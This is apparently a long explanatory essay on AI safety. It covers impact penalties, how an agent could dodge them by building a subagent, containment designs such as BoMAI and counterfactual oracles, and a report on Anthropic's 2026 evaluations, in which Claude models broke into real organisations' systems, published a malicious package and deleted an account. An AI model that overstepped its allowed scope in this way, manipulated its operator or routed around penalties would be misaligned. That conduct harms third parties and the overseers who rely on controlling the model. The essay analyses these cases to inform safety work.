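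The agent also closes the door, because the comparison goes back to the start. But this is the inaction baseline again, and the 2020 paper shows that in worlds without chance events the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability, so offsetting should return as well. We want the agent to undo the effect of opening the door, but not the effect of rescuing the vase from the belt. The baseline cannot distinguish the two, because the difference is that the rescue was the purpose of the task.

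Doing nothing is also sometimes a poor standard of safety. If an agent is driving on a winding road, letting go of the wheel causes a crash within seconds. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome is worse. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might conclude that letting go is the least disruptive action. A default of following the road would be better, but someone would have to define it for that task.

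### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test these methods in a less tidy environment. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living square dies unless it has two or three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can grow into a large one. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns none for nearby green patterns, which are easily destroyed. The side-effect score measures how much the green patterns at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

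Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with no penalty, which learned their tasks but did a lot of damage. They then added a simple penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. In levels with spawners, which keep producing new life at random, these agents preferred to destroy the spawner. This is the same interference as with the sushi.

Computing reachability between all pairs of states is infeasible in SafeLife, which has billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) made AUP practical there by using one auxiliary goal. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They then compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty on four tasks, usually with four sets of eight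 levels and five random seeds per set.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough to help. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to pursue most goals, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. When they varied the settings on the first task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent. They also tested the agents on the levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. When they made the penalty too heavy, the agent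 stopped moving. The simple penalty on changed squares prevented more damage than AUP on the second and third tasks, where the world is static, but near spawners it usually left the agent with no reward.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have still not settled on a definition of low impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and found the concept elusive, especially in a form that an AI could use. Language models add another difficulty, because an agent that writes code or sends emails has no list of possible states from which to calculate reachability or Q_i.

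Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to such agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with the opinions of other models. Each overseer j gives an action a score q_j(s, a), and the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ over j of |q_j(s, a) − q_j(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a cautious default action. The system selects the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own score. It also adjusts λ after every step by adding η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is 1 if the step caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate that the designers will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. If α and η are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. It takes nine clean steps to cancel one violation, which pushes the long-run rate towards one in ten. This largely solves Armstrong and Levinstein's problem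 of choosing μ, as long as occasional violations are tolerable and someone detects them.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of unethical behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. These are the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
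|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |

The last figure for violations is zero by definition, because the default is the available action with the fewest violations and the figure includes only violations beyond that minimum.

In a second experiment, a coding agent tried to fix 300 software problems, and half of its most thorough solutions came with a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. When the target was 5 per cent, the system accepted flawed code in 5.0 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent without a penalty. But it solved only 14.3 per cent of the problems instead of 29 per cent, hardly more than the 12 per cent it would have solved by always choosing the least thorough solution.

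This method gives up part of the original aim. In the games, each overseer watched for one kind of problem, such as harm or dishonesty, so the designers had already listed the relevant harms. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the overseers' scores differ at least slightly between the default and every other action. If every overseer scores a harmful action the same as the default, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will deter the agent. Overman and Bayati add that a method that controls the average rate of violations is not well suited to rare catastrophes.

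Other safeguards for language-model agents restrict particular actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The standard lets providers label their tools "destructive", but the label is advisory. A wrong label would have the same effect as a harm missing from H.

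### Missing features and other people's reactions

A penalty can't count a change that the description of the state leaves out. If two situations have the same description, every reachability and every Q_i is the same in both, so moving from one to the other incurs no penalty. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't help, because each is a function of the same description. Suppose a robot's state records the position of every object in the boiler owner's flat but not the air in the flat above. The penalty would count moving a chair, but not letting carbon monoxide into the neighbour's bedroom. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using a vast number of varied variables. This makes it harder to cause a large change that affects none of them, but a harm to one person might still go undetected.

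The gridworlds also left out people's reactions. The people in them followed fixed scripts, pacing back and forth or eating whatever arrived on the belt. To calculate a penalty among real people, an agent would have to predict what they would do after its action and what they would have done otherwise. The sycophancy experiments suggest this would be hard, since most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly predicted how a chatbot would affect people's decisions.

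Several agents can also cause a large change together while each has little impact, as the waiting robotaxis did in San Francisco. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise this risk and also describe a way to use it. In their example, two AIs aim a laser to deflect an asteroid, with one calculating the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be low. They suggest preventing unwanted combinations by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and say it doesn't prove that no others remain.

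### The subagent problem

An agent can also avoid a penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, to do the work. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that AUP is vulnerable to this because it measures only what the first agent could do. The subagent is part of the environment, even though the first agent designed it.

Suppose robot A is in a warehouse and earns reward for every box that leaves the shelves, whoever moves it. Its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button eight steps away, which is worth one point, and the discount factor is 0.9. If A walks towards the button, Q is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. If it waits one step first, Q is 0.9⁹ = 0.387. Before weighting by λ, the penalty for a step towards the button is therefore (0.430 − 0.387)/0.387 = 0.11, and the penalty for a step away is 0.10. Emptying the shelves takes 200 steps, so A's unweighted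 penalty just for walking would be at least 20.

Now suppose A can build a second robot, B, from parts within its reach. It gives B this program: "If A sets off for the button, do nothing. If A stands still, empty the shelves." After each step of building, A is still eight steps from the button, as it would be if it had done nothing. Q is 0.387 either way, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero when A switches B on, because B would do nothing if A went to the button. From then on A stands still, and the penalty for a no-op is zero by definition.

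| What A does | Boxes removed | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the boxes itself | All | At least 20 |
| Builds B and stands still | All | 0 |
| Builds a clumsy B that would delay A by one step | All | 0.1 |

Armstrong's argument is theoretical, and none of the gridworld or SafeLife experiments gave an agent the parts to build a second one. The plan also works only if the agent understands its penalty well enough to program B to get around it. A weak agent would probably not find this plan, but impact measures are meant for powerful agents.

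### Repairs for the subagent problem

Inaction rollouts are an obvious fix. Before switching B on, A would have to simulate standing still while B works. If the red button is the only auxiliary goal, this doesn't change the penalty, because B doesn't affect A's path to the button. Suppose we add a second auxiliary goal, touching a particular box five steps away, which is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. If B carries the box 20 steps further away, this value falls to 0.9²⁵ = 0.072, and the penalty at the end of the rollout is (0.590 − 0.072)/(0.430 + 0.590), or about 0.51.

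A would now incur a penalty for building B, but still only about a fortieth of the penalty for doing the work itself. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong makes the general point that a penalty for creating a subagent is not enough unless it exceeds the penalty for not creating one. With AUP's scaling, it often won't. If A incurs the penalty only once, and B only reduces A's abilities, the penalty cannot be more than 1, because at worst every Q_i falls to zero. A could also tell B to wait until the rollout is over.

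The inaction baseline works better. It compares the warehouse with one in which A never built B, so A receives a penalty of about 0.51 at every step while the box is out of place. According to *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, building a subagent brings no advantage under this baseline if the penalty depends only on the state of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein's variables do. AUP still has a loophole because its penalty depends on A's abilities. The penalty can stop A from losing abilities, but B can become very powerful without making A any more able to reach the button. B can also promise to restore things whenever A asks, so that A's abilities appear unchanged even though A never asks. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* uses such a promise to keep the penalty low even under the inaction baseline. A designer who adopts this baseline also has to accept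 offsetting again.

The penalty could also include B's abilities, but the designers would then need a general definition of a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that one exists. A could push a boulder down a slope instead of building a robot, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve with a different goal. A penalty that covered the abilities of everything in the environment would also discourage A from teaching a person something useful.

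Overman and Bayati's method doesn't depend on the main agent's abilities, so its overseers could object when an agent tries to start another one. If they don't, the guarantee no longer holds, because it assumes that the default action never causes a violation. Once a harmful subagent is running, the damage can continue even if the main agent chooses the default at every step.

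## Containment proposals: what counts as inside the box

Containment limits the channels through which an AI system can affect or learn about the world, so that fewer effects are possible, whereas an impact measure lets an agent act in the world and penalises the effects. But a useful system needs at least one channel, because somebody has to read its answers. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore put the reader in the box too. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their agent eventually has no reason to influence anything outside the box. It can still influence the outside world through the reader, who eventually leaves the box.

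### A sealed room with an operator inside

The proposal starts from a problem with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. Designers intend to reward completed tasks, but a powerful agent could earn more by taking control of whatever provides the reward and stopping people from interfering. Such an agent would be doing what its objective requires, not malfunctioning.

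Cohen and colleagues call their alternative Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its only actions are short texts on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each session, or episode, has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and every remaining step earns zero reward. A new episode starts only when an operator is inside and the door has locked again.

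The agent is "myopic" because it maximises only the expected reward of the current episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60, having given a reward of 0.8 for each step. The agent's total is then fixed at 48. A plan to gain power in the outside world could take effect only after the operator had left through the door, so it could not raise that total.

The operator is not there as a guard. Some work, such as a research proposal, needs a human judge because no program can score it. A second person, the mentor, chooses the agent's actions in some episodes so that the agent can learn from them. An agent that explored by itself might have to try dangerous actions to find out what they do. The probability of calling the mentor is

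p = min(1, η × IG),

where IG is the information the agent expects to gain and η is a constant. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn and p falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn.

### Why the agent would ignore the outside world

Even if influencing the outside world is useless to the agent, it might not know that. It has to learn how its surroundings work, starting from a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it.

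An agent's experience cannot always rule out a dangerous model of its reward. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models have predicted every reward correctly. But an agent that plans with the second model has a reason to care about what the operator does after leaving.

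Cohen and colleagues break the tie by penalising models that use a lot of memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine has only ℓ cells of tape to work on. Between episodes it has an unlimited tape but cannot output any rewards. A model can therefore leave the outside world frozen while the door is shut and compute outside events afterwards. The model in which somebody alters the memory can't do this, because it has to compute those later events before it can output the reward.

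A model's prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of cells the model needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen-world model needs 100 cells and the altered-memory model needs 110. If they are otherwise equally probable, a β of 0.5 makes the frozen-world model 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable, and a β of 0.1 makes it ten billion times as probable. Evidence doesn't change this ratio as long as both models make the same predictions.

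Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Their theorem is then

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode i₀ onwards, BoMAI plans only with benign models) = 1.

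In the proof, enough evidence makes the most probable model as accurate as the assumption requires. If β is small enough, this model very probably also ends up using no more memory than the perfectly accurate model. By the assumption, a model that meets both conditions is benign. An agent that plans with a benign model expects no reward from changing the outside world, so it has no incentive to try.

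### How well the assumptions hold up

The memory assumption is plausible, since a room and its surroundings should take more space to model than the room alone, but the evidence for it is thin. In the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at ten simulated control tasks and found the smallest neural network that had done well on each. The networks were 8 to 20 units wide for tasks with two or three variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24. The fourfold difference between those last two suggests that memory depends on more than the size of the environment. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no such data and don't claim to have settled the matter. The assumption also covers every possible model, so one compact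 exception could defeat the proof.

A small β can also delay the agent's switch to an accurate model. Suppose a crude model needs only 60 cells and the accurate one needs 100. With β at 0.1, the crude model starts out 10⁴⁰ times as probable as the accurate one. If each episode doubles the odds in favour of the accurate model, it needs 133 episodes to catch up, compared with 40 if β is 0.5. Until then, the agent may plan with a model that is neither accurate nor benign. The theorem puts no upper limit on i₀, so the period T in the general safety claim begins at an unknown date.

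Cohen invited criticism of an earlier draft in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and paid small prizes for the best comments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued there that a guarantee about the distant future is easier to obtain than it looks, because each time the agent acts on a false model, it tests that model, and a model that keeps failing loses its influence. So an agent could behave dangerously several times and still satisfy the theorem, as long as nothing irreversible happened first. Cohen replied that the proof was deliberately designed not to rely on this kind of trial and error.

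The published paper adds an informal argument about the early episodes. The mentor can quickly teach the agent that an open door means no more reward, probably long before the agent knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. This order of learning seems likely, but nobody has proved it.

The argument also depends on a room that no information can leave while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues sketch one that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, surrounds the structure. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside.

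Their case for this design starts with a list of the ways information can travel: waves through matter, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. They even consider the neutrinos that the operator's body would block, about one every few years. The thoroughness is justified because, as Cohen wrote in the forum discussion, the agent lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure".

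### No incentive to cause an effect, and no effect

Suppose the room is secure and the agent has learned a benign model. The theorem then describes the agent's reasons for acting, but not the consequences of its actions. The agent chooses the answer

a* = argmax over a of E[R | a],

where R is its reward for the episode. Let W be the state of the outside world a year later. W can't affect R, so it plays no part in the choice. But a* can affect W, because the operator leaves with the answer and may act on it.

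For example, an operator at a seed company asks how to protect a crop from beetles, and the agent can offer two proposals.

| Proposal | Reward from the operator | Result a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the crops | 0.85 | Fewer beetles |
| Use a new spray | 0.90 | Fewer beetles and hardly any bees |

The agent recommends the spray because the operator finds it slightly more convincing. It would make the same choice if the spray were harmless to bees. Killing bees is neither its goal nor a means to it, but the agent has no reason to spare them. The gas boiler in the first example likewise did not need to poison the neighbour to do its job. An impact measure might have penalised the spray if the agent foresaw the damage, but BoMAI's objective does not include one.

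Cohen accepts the distinction. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai objected to calling the agent benign, because an agent that wants the operator's approval might teach the operator persuasive but harmful ideas, which the operator might then spread, although the agent never aimed at this. Cohen replied that nobody can rule out side effects of what happens in the room, because "these side effects are the only reason it's useful". The published paper's title uses "unambitious", a word that came up in this exchange.

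Cohen still thought a catastrophe of this kind unlikely, because surprising outcomes usually happen only when something optimises for them. That is a fair reason to doubt that an agent would cause human extinction by accident. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an agent would cause ordinary harm, since nobody was optimising for the robotaxi jams in San Francisco or the loss of Ariane 5.

Inside the room, the agent does have an incentive to influence the operator. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent correctly says yes, the operator will leave and the agent will get no more reward, so it does better by saying no. Cohen conceded that the operator has to be able to judge the task without leaving the room. On difficult questions, the agent therefore learns to give answers that sound plausible, whether or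 not they are true.

Cohen and colleagues reply that people can recover from a bad answer. The operators can test a proposal outside the box, learn why it failed and come back better informed. They can also ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. Dai points out that the agent would optimise this argument to sound convincing too, so the operators would need an argument against that argument, and so on. If every argument has three possible replies, there are 59,049 chains of ten replies to check. Cohen agrees that the search grows exponentially.

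The 2021 paper therefore suggests putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. This would help if misleading arguments are harder to make than to expose, a premise Dai questioned. Another variant rewards the agent for text that helps the operator make accurate predictions, so its reward depends on facts as well as the operator's opinion.

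Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They answer that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the danger. But the operator can't always do nothing, because the agent is useful only if the operator sometimes acts on what they learned in the room.

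### An oracle that earns reward only for unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines an oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for accurate predictions and is asked whether a bank will fail this month. If it says yes, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. If it says no, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either prediction can make itself true, so a reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer the harmless one. The counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to influence the reader.

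Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle no reward for any answer that people read. With a small probability, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², for which an honest estimate has the best expected score. The oracle therefore does best with o = E[F | erasure], its estimate of what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

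Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction, an oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would look for the x that satisfies x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, which is 10.5.

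| Oracle | Prediction | Profit after people read it |
|---|---|---|
| No oracle | None | 6 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |
| Oracle rewarded after publication | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The third oracle's prediction of 10.5 is exactly right, but only because the prediction itself raised the profit by 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. The counterfactual oracle's prediction is right only when nobody reads it.

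*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acts on them. A forecast of how many people a flood would kill without a warning helps a city decide whether to evacuate. The paper also describes a version of the oracle whose answers are erased only in the model it uses for planning, so users don't lose any real answers.

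In the original design, the automatic system has to be able to check the outcome, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate it. To find out whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test it even when the oracle's answer is hidden. After an answer is hidden, users must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Training can also be slow. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores.

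BoMAI's operator is inside the box and decides the reward, so the agent gains by influencing the operator. The counterfactual oracle's readers are outside the box, and the oracle influences them even though it gains nothing by doing so. The company's profit rose from 6 to 7.8 because people read the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers, such as yes and no, to limit what can leave the box. The designers have to judge which lists are safe. Combining safe lists may still be dangerous, because two oracles that each choose among 32 messages can jointly express 1,024.

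### The circuit that became a radio

Any list of channels into or out of a box may be incomplete. *The evolved radio and its implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which the missing channel was radio. Layzell wanted to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, here 25,000 times per second. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors in different ways on a board of programmable switches, measured each circuit's output, and bred new circuits from those with the best scores.

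Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. When the researchers examined these circuits with an oscilloscope, they found that they did not oscillate steadily. Layzell's scoring rule had encouraged this by rewarding any strong output, even noise. The rule was meant to get evolution started, because transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate. Each measurement lasted two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

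Radio was one of several unplanned influences. Despite good power supplies and extensive filtering, some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope that Layzell used to measure them and failed when he unplugged it.

Bird and Layzell concluded that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences exist. The same limitation applies to safety proofs. Cohen and colleagues' causal diagram allows influence between the room and the outside world only between episodes. Their proof would not apply to a real room that had another channel, although it would still be valid for the diagram.

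BoMAI's Faraday cage would probably have blocked these signals, and the circuits received information rather than sending it out, so the experiment is not evidence that BoMAI's room would leak. But the researchers knew that radio waves exist and had no reason to think they mattered for this task, and a blind search for high scores still found a way to use them. A similar gap appeared in Anthropic's cyber evaluations of 2026, where a simulation was connected to the internet.

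### Embedded agents and the Cartesian boundary

Containment proofs usually treat the agent and the world as two separate things that exchange messages. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Researchers call the line between such an agent and its world a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from matter.

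BoMAI builds on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI has the same boundary, across which the agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways:

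- It has no well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as everything else.

Any real computer is like Emmy. The evolved circuit had an official output and an aerial that nobody had designed. BoMAI's reward is a physical state of a memory cell, which people can alter. The memory penalty discourages the agent from making plans that depend on this, but the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

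The theorems about BoMAI also require the true environment to be among its world-models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no computer embedded in that world is large enough to do. A practical version would have to use rough models that are all at least slightly false. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well also need a true model in the collection. Without one, an agent can still predict fairly well but may misjudge cause and effect, which a benign model has to get right.

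Self-knowledge can undermine an agent's ability to compare options. If it can work out from its own program that it will choose action A, then action B has probability zero, and calculating the expected reward given B requires dividing zero by zero. Alexei never faces this problem because his decisions are not part of the game he is modelling.

An embedded agent's predictions are part of the world they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road, while the builders look at each map and build the road differently, so no map can be right. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, but users who read the prediction are not in the situation it describes.

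Hutter has since taken up these criticisms himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) aim to state precisely how AIXI is commonly said to fail as an embedded agent, and to prove that these failures occur. They do this mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

Cohen and colleagues defend their idealised agent as a first step. They compare it to minimax, an exhaustive method for choosing moves in a game, which people understood long before anyone built a program like AlphaZero that played Go at a superhuman level. They hope that designers of practical systems can adopt the sealed room and the short episodes, "with proper analysis and justification". For a physical computer, that analysis would have to cover the hardware, the walls and what the operator does after going home.

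## Anthropic's cyber evaluations: a simulation connected to the internet

The sealed room in Cohen and colleagues' proof is hypothetical, but AI developers already test models for dangerous abilities in closed environments. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during such tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Their instructions were to attack fictional companies on a network with no internet connection, but the network was connected to the internet and nobody had checked.

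### Why the models ran without safeguards

All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to test hacking skill. The evaluators hide secret information, the "flag", on another machine and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. They provide a fictional scenario but don't prescribe a method. The attempts, or runs, that led to these incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

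Anthropic tests models this way before release to find out what they can do and which safeguards they need. Its released models come with classifiers, programs that block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Evaluators leave the classifiers off because the programs would stop the test early, and the result would measure the safeguards instead of the model's ability. When Anthropic later ran its current classifiers on the transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), probably because the instructions describe an attack. The models in these incidents still had their safety training, which is part of the model itself.

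The argument that this was safe had two premises, that everything in the exercise was invented and that nothing connected the exercise to the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that such tests may appear to carry little risk because "nothing inside them is real". This first premise was true, but it protects real people only if the second is also true. In the general safety claim, the closed network is part of A. Anthropic had also separated the tests from its own sensitive systems and customer data, which protected Anthropic from the model but did not protect anyone else.

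### An open connection and a sentence in the prompt

The exercises came from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July.

Before the first run, somebody could easily have tested for internet access by trying to open an outside web page from each machine. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had begun a company-wide effort in April to harden its own systems, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This effort missed evaluations, especially those that ran in other companies'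 environments.

The sentence in the prompt described a boundary without enforcing it, and it gave the model a reason to misread what it found. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic website is only weak evidence that the internet is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that everything it can reach is simulated, and that each thing it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven observations, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. But if the model assumes that a good simulation would look exactly the same, each observation is equally likely either way, and no number of them will shift the odds.

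The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic now wants every prompt to do so, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies when somebody has left a connection open, but its effect may fade quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of a run of nearly 1,900 actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays started in the middle of an attack, so an instruction given at the outset might work better, but the network would still need to be closed.

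### The four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four cases.

| Model | What led it outside | How it explained the real systems | What ended the run or the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had made its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | A real company, included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
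| Mythos 5 | Its plan required a public software registry | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target had shut down | A replica of the internet | It recognised a real company |

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular had given this company almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model failed to get the user's name from the intended target, came across the real company's website and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped because of this.

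Mythos 5 harmed a company it had not set out to attack. It published a software package with hidden malicious code on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that routinely check new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its login credentials, and the model used them to enter a live database. According to Anthropic, the model "did not even know the company existed" when it uploaded the package. Like the neighbour in the boiler example, this company would not have been on anyone's list of who might be affected.

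The package left traces that outsiders could find. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), reports that a member of an online group that tracks AI agents had correctly identified the package.

In the other two incidents, the exercise had stopped working. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but a configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to end the task seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

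A working way to quit might have prevented some of this. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before a run that the task can be solved.

### From 141,006 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random check of 500 transcripts would have had a 2 per cent chance of including any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

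This review also had a boundary, the set of runs with possible internet access, and Anthropic drew it too narrowly. The AI agent it used to search for the relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included the fourth incident, which happened in January, although Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents happened in April.

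Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another serious case. But the four incidents it found were already known, so finding them again doesn't show how many unknown ones it would miss. Claude made the final judgement, and some Claude models had misread the same kind of evidence during the incidents.

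### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

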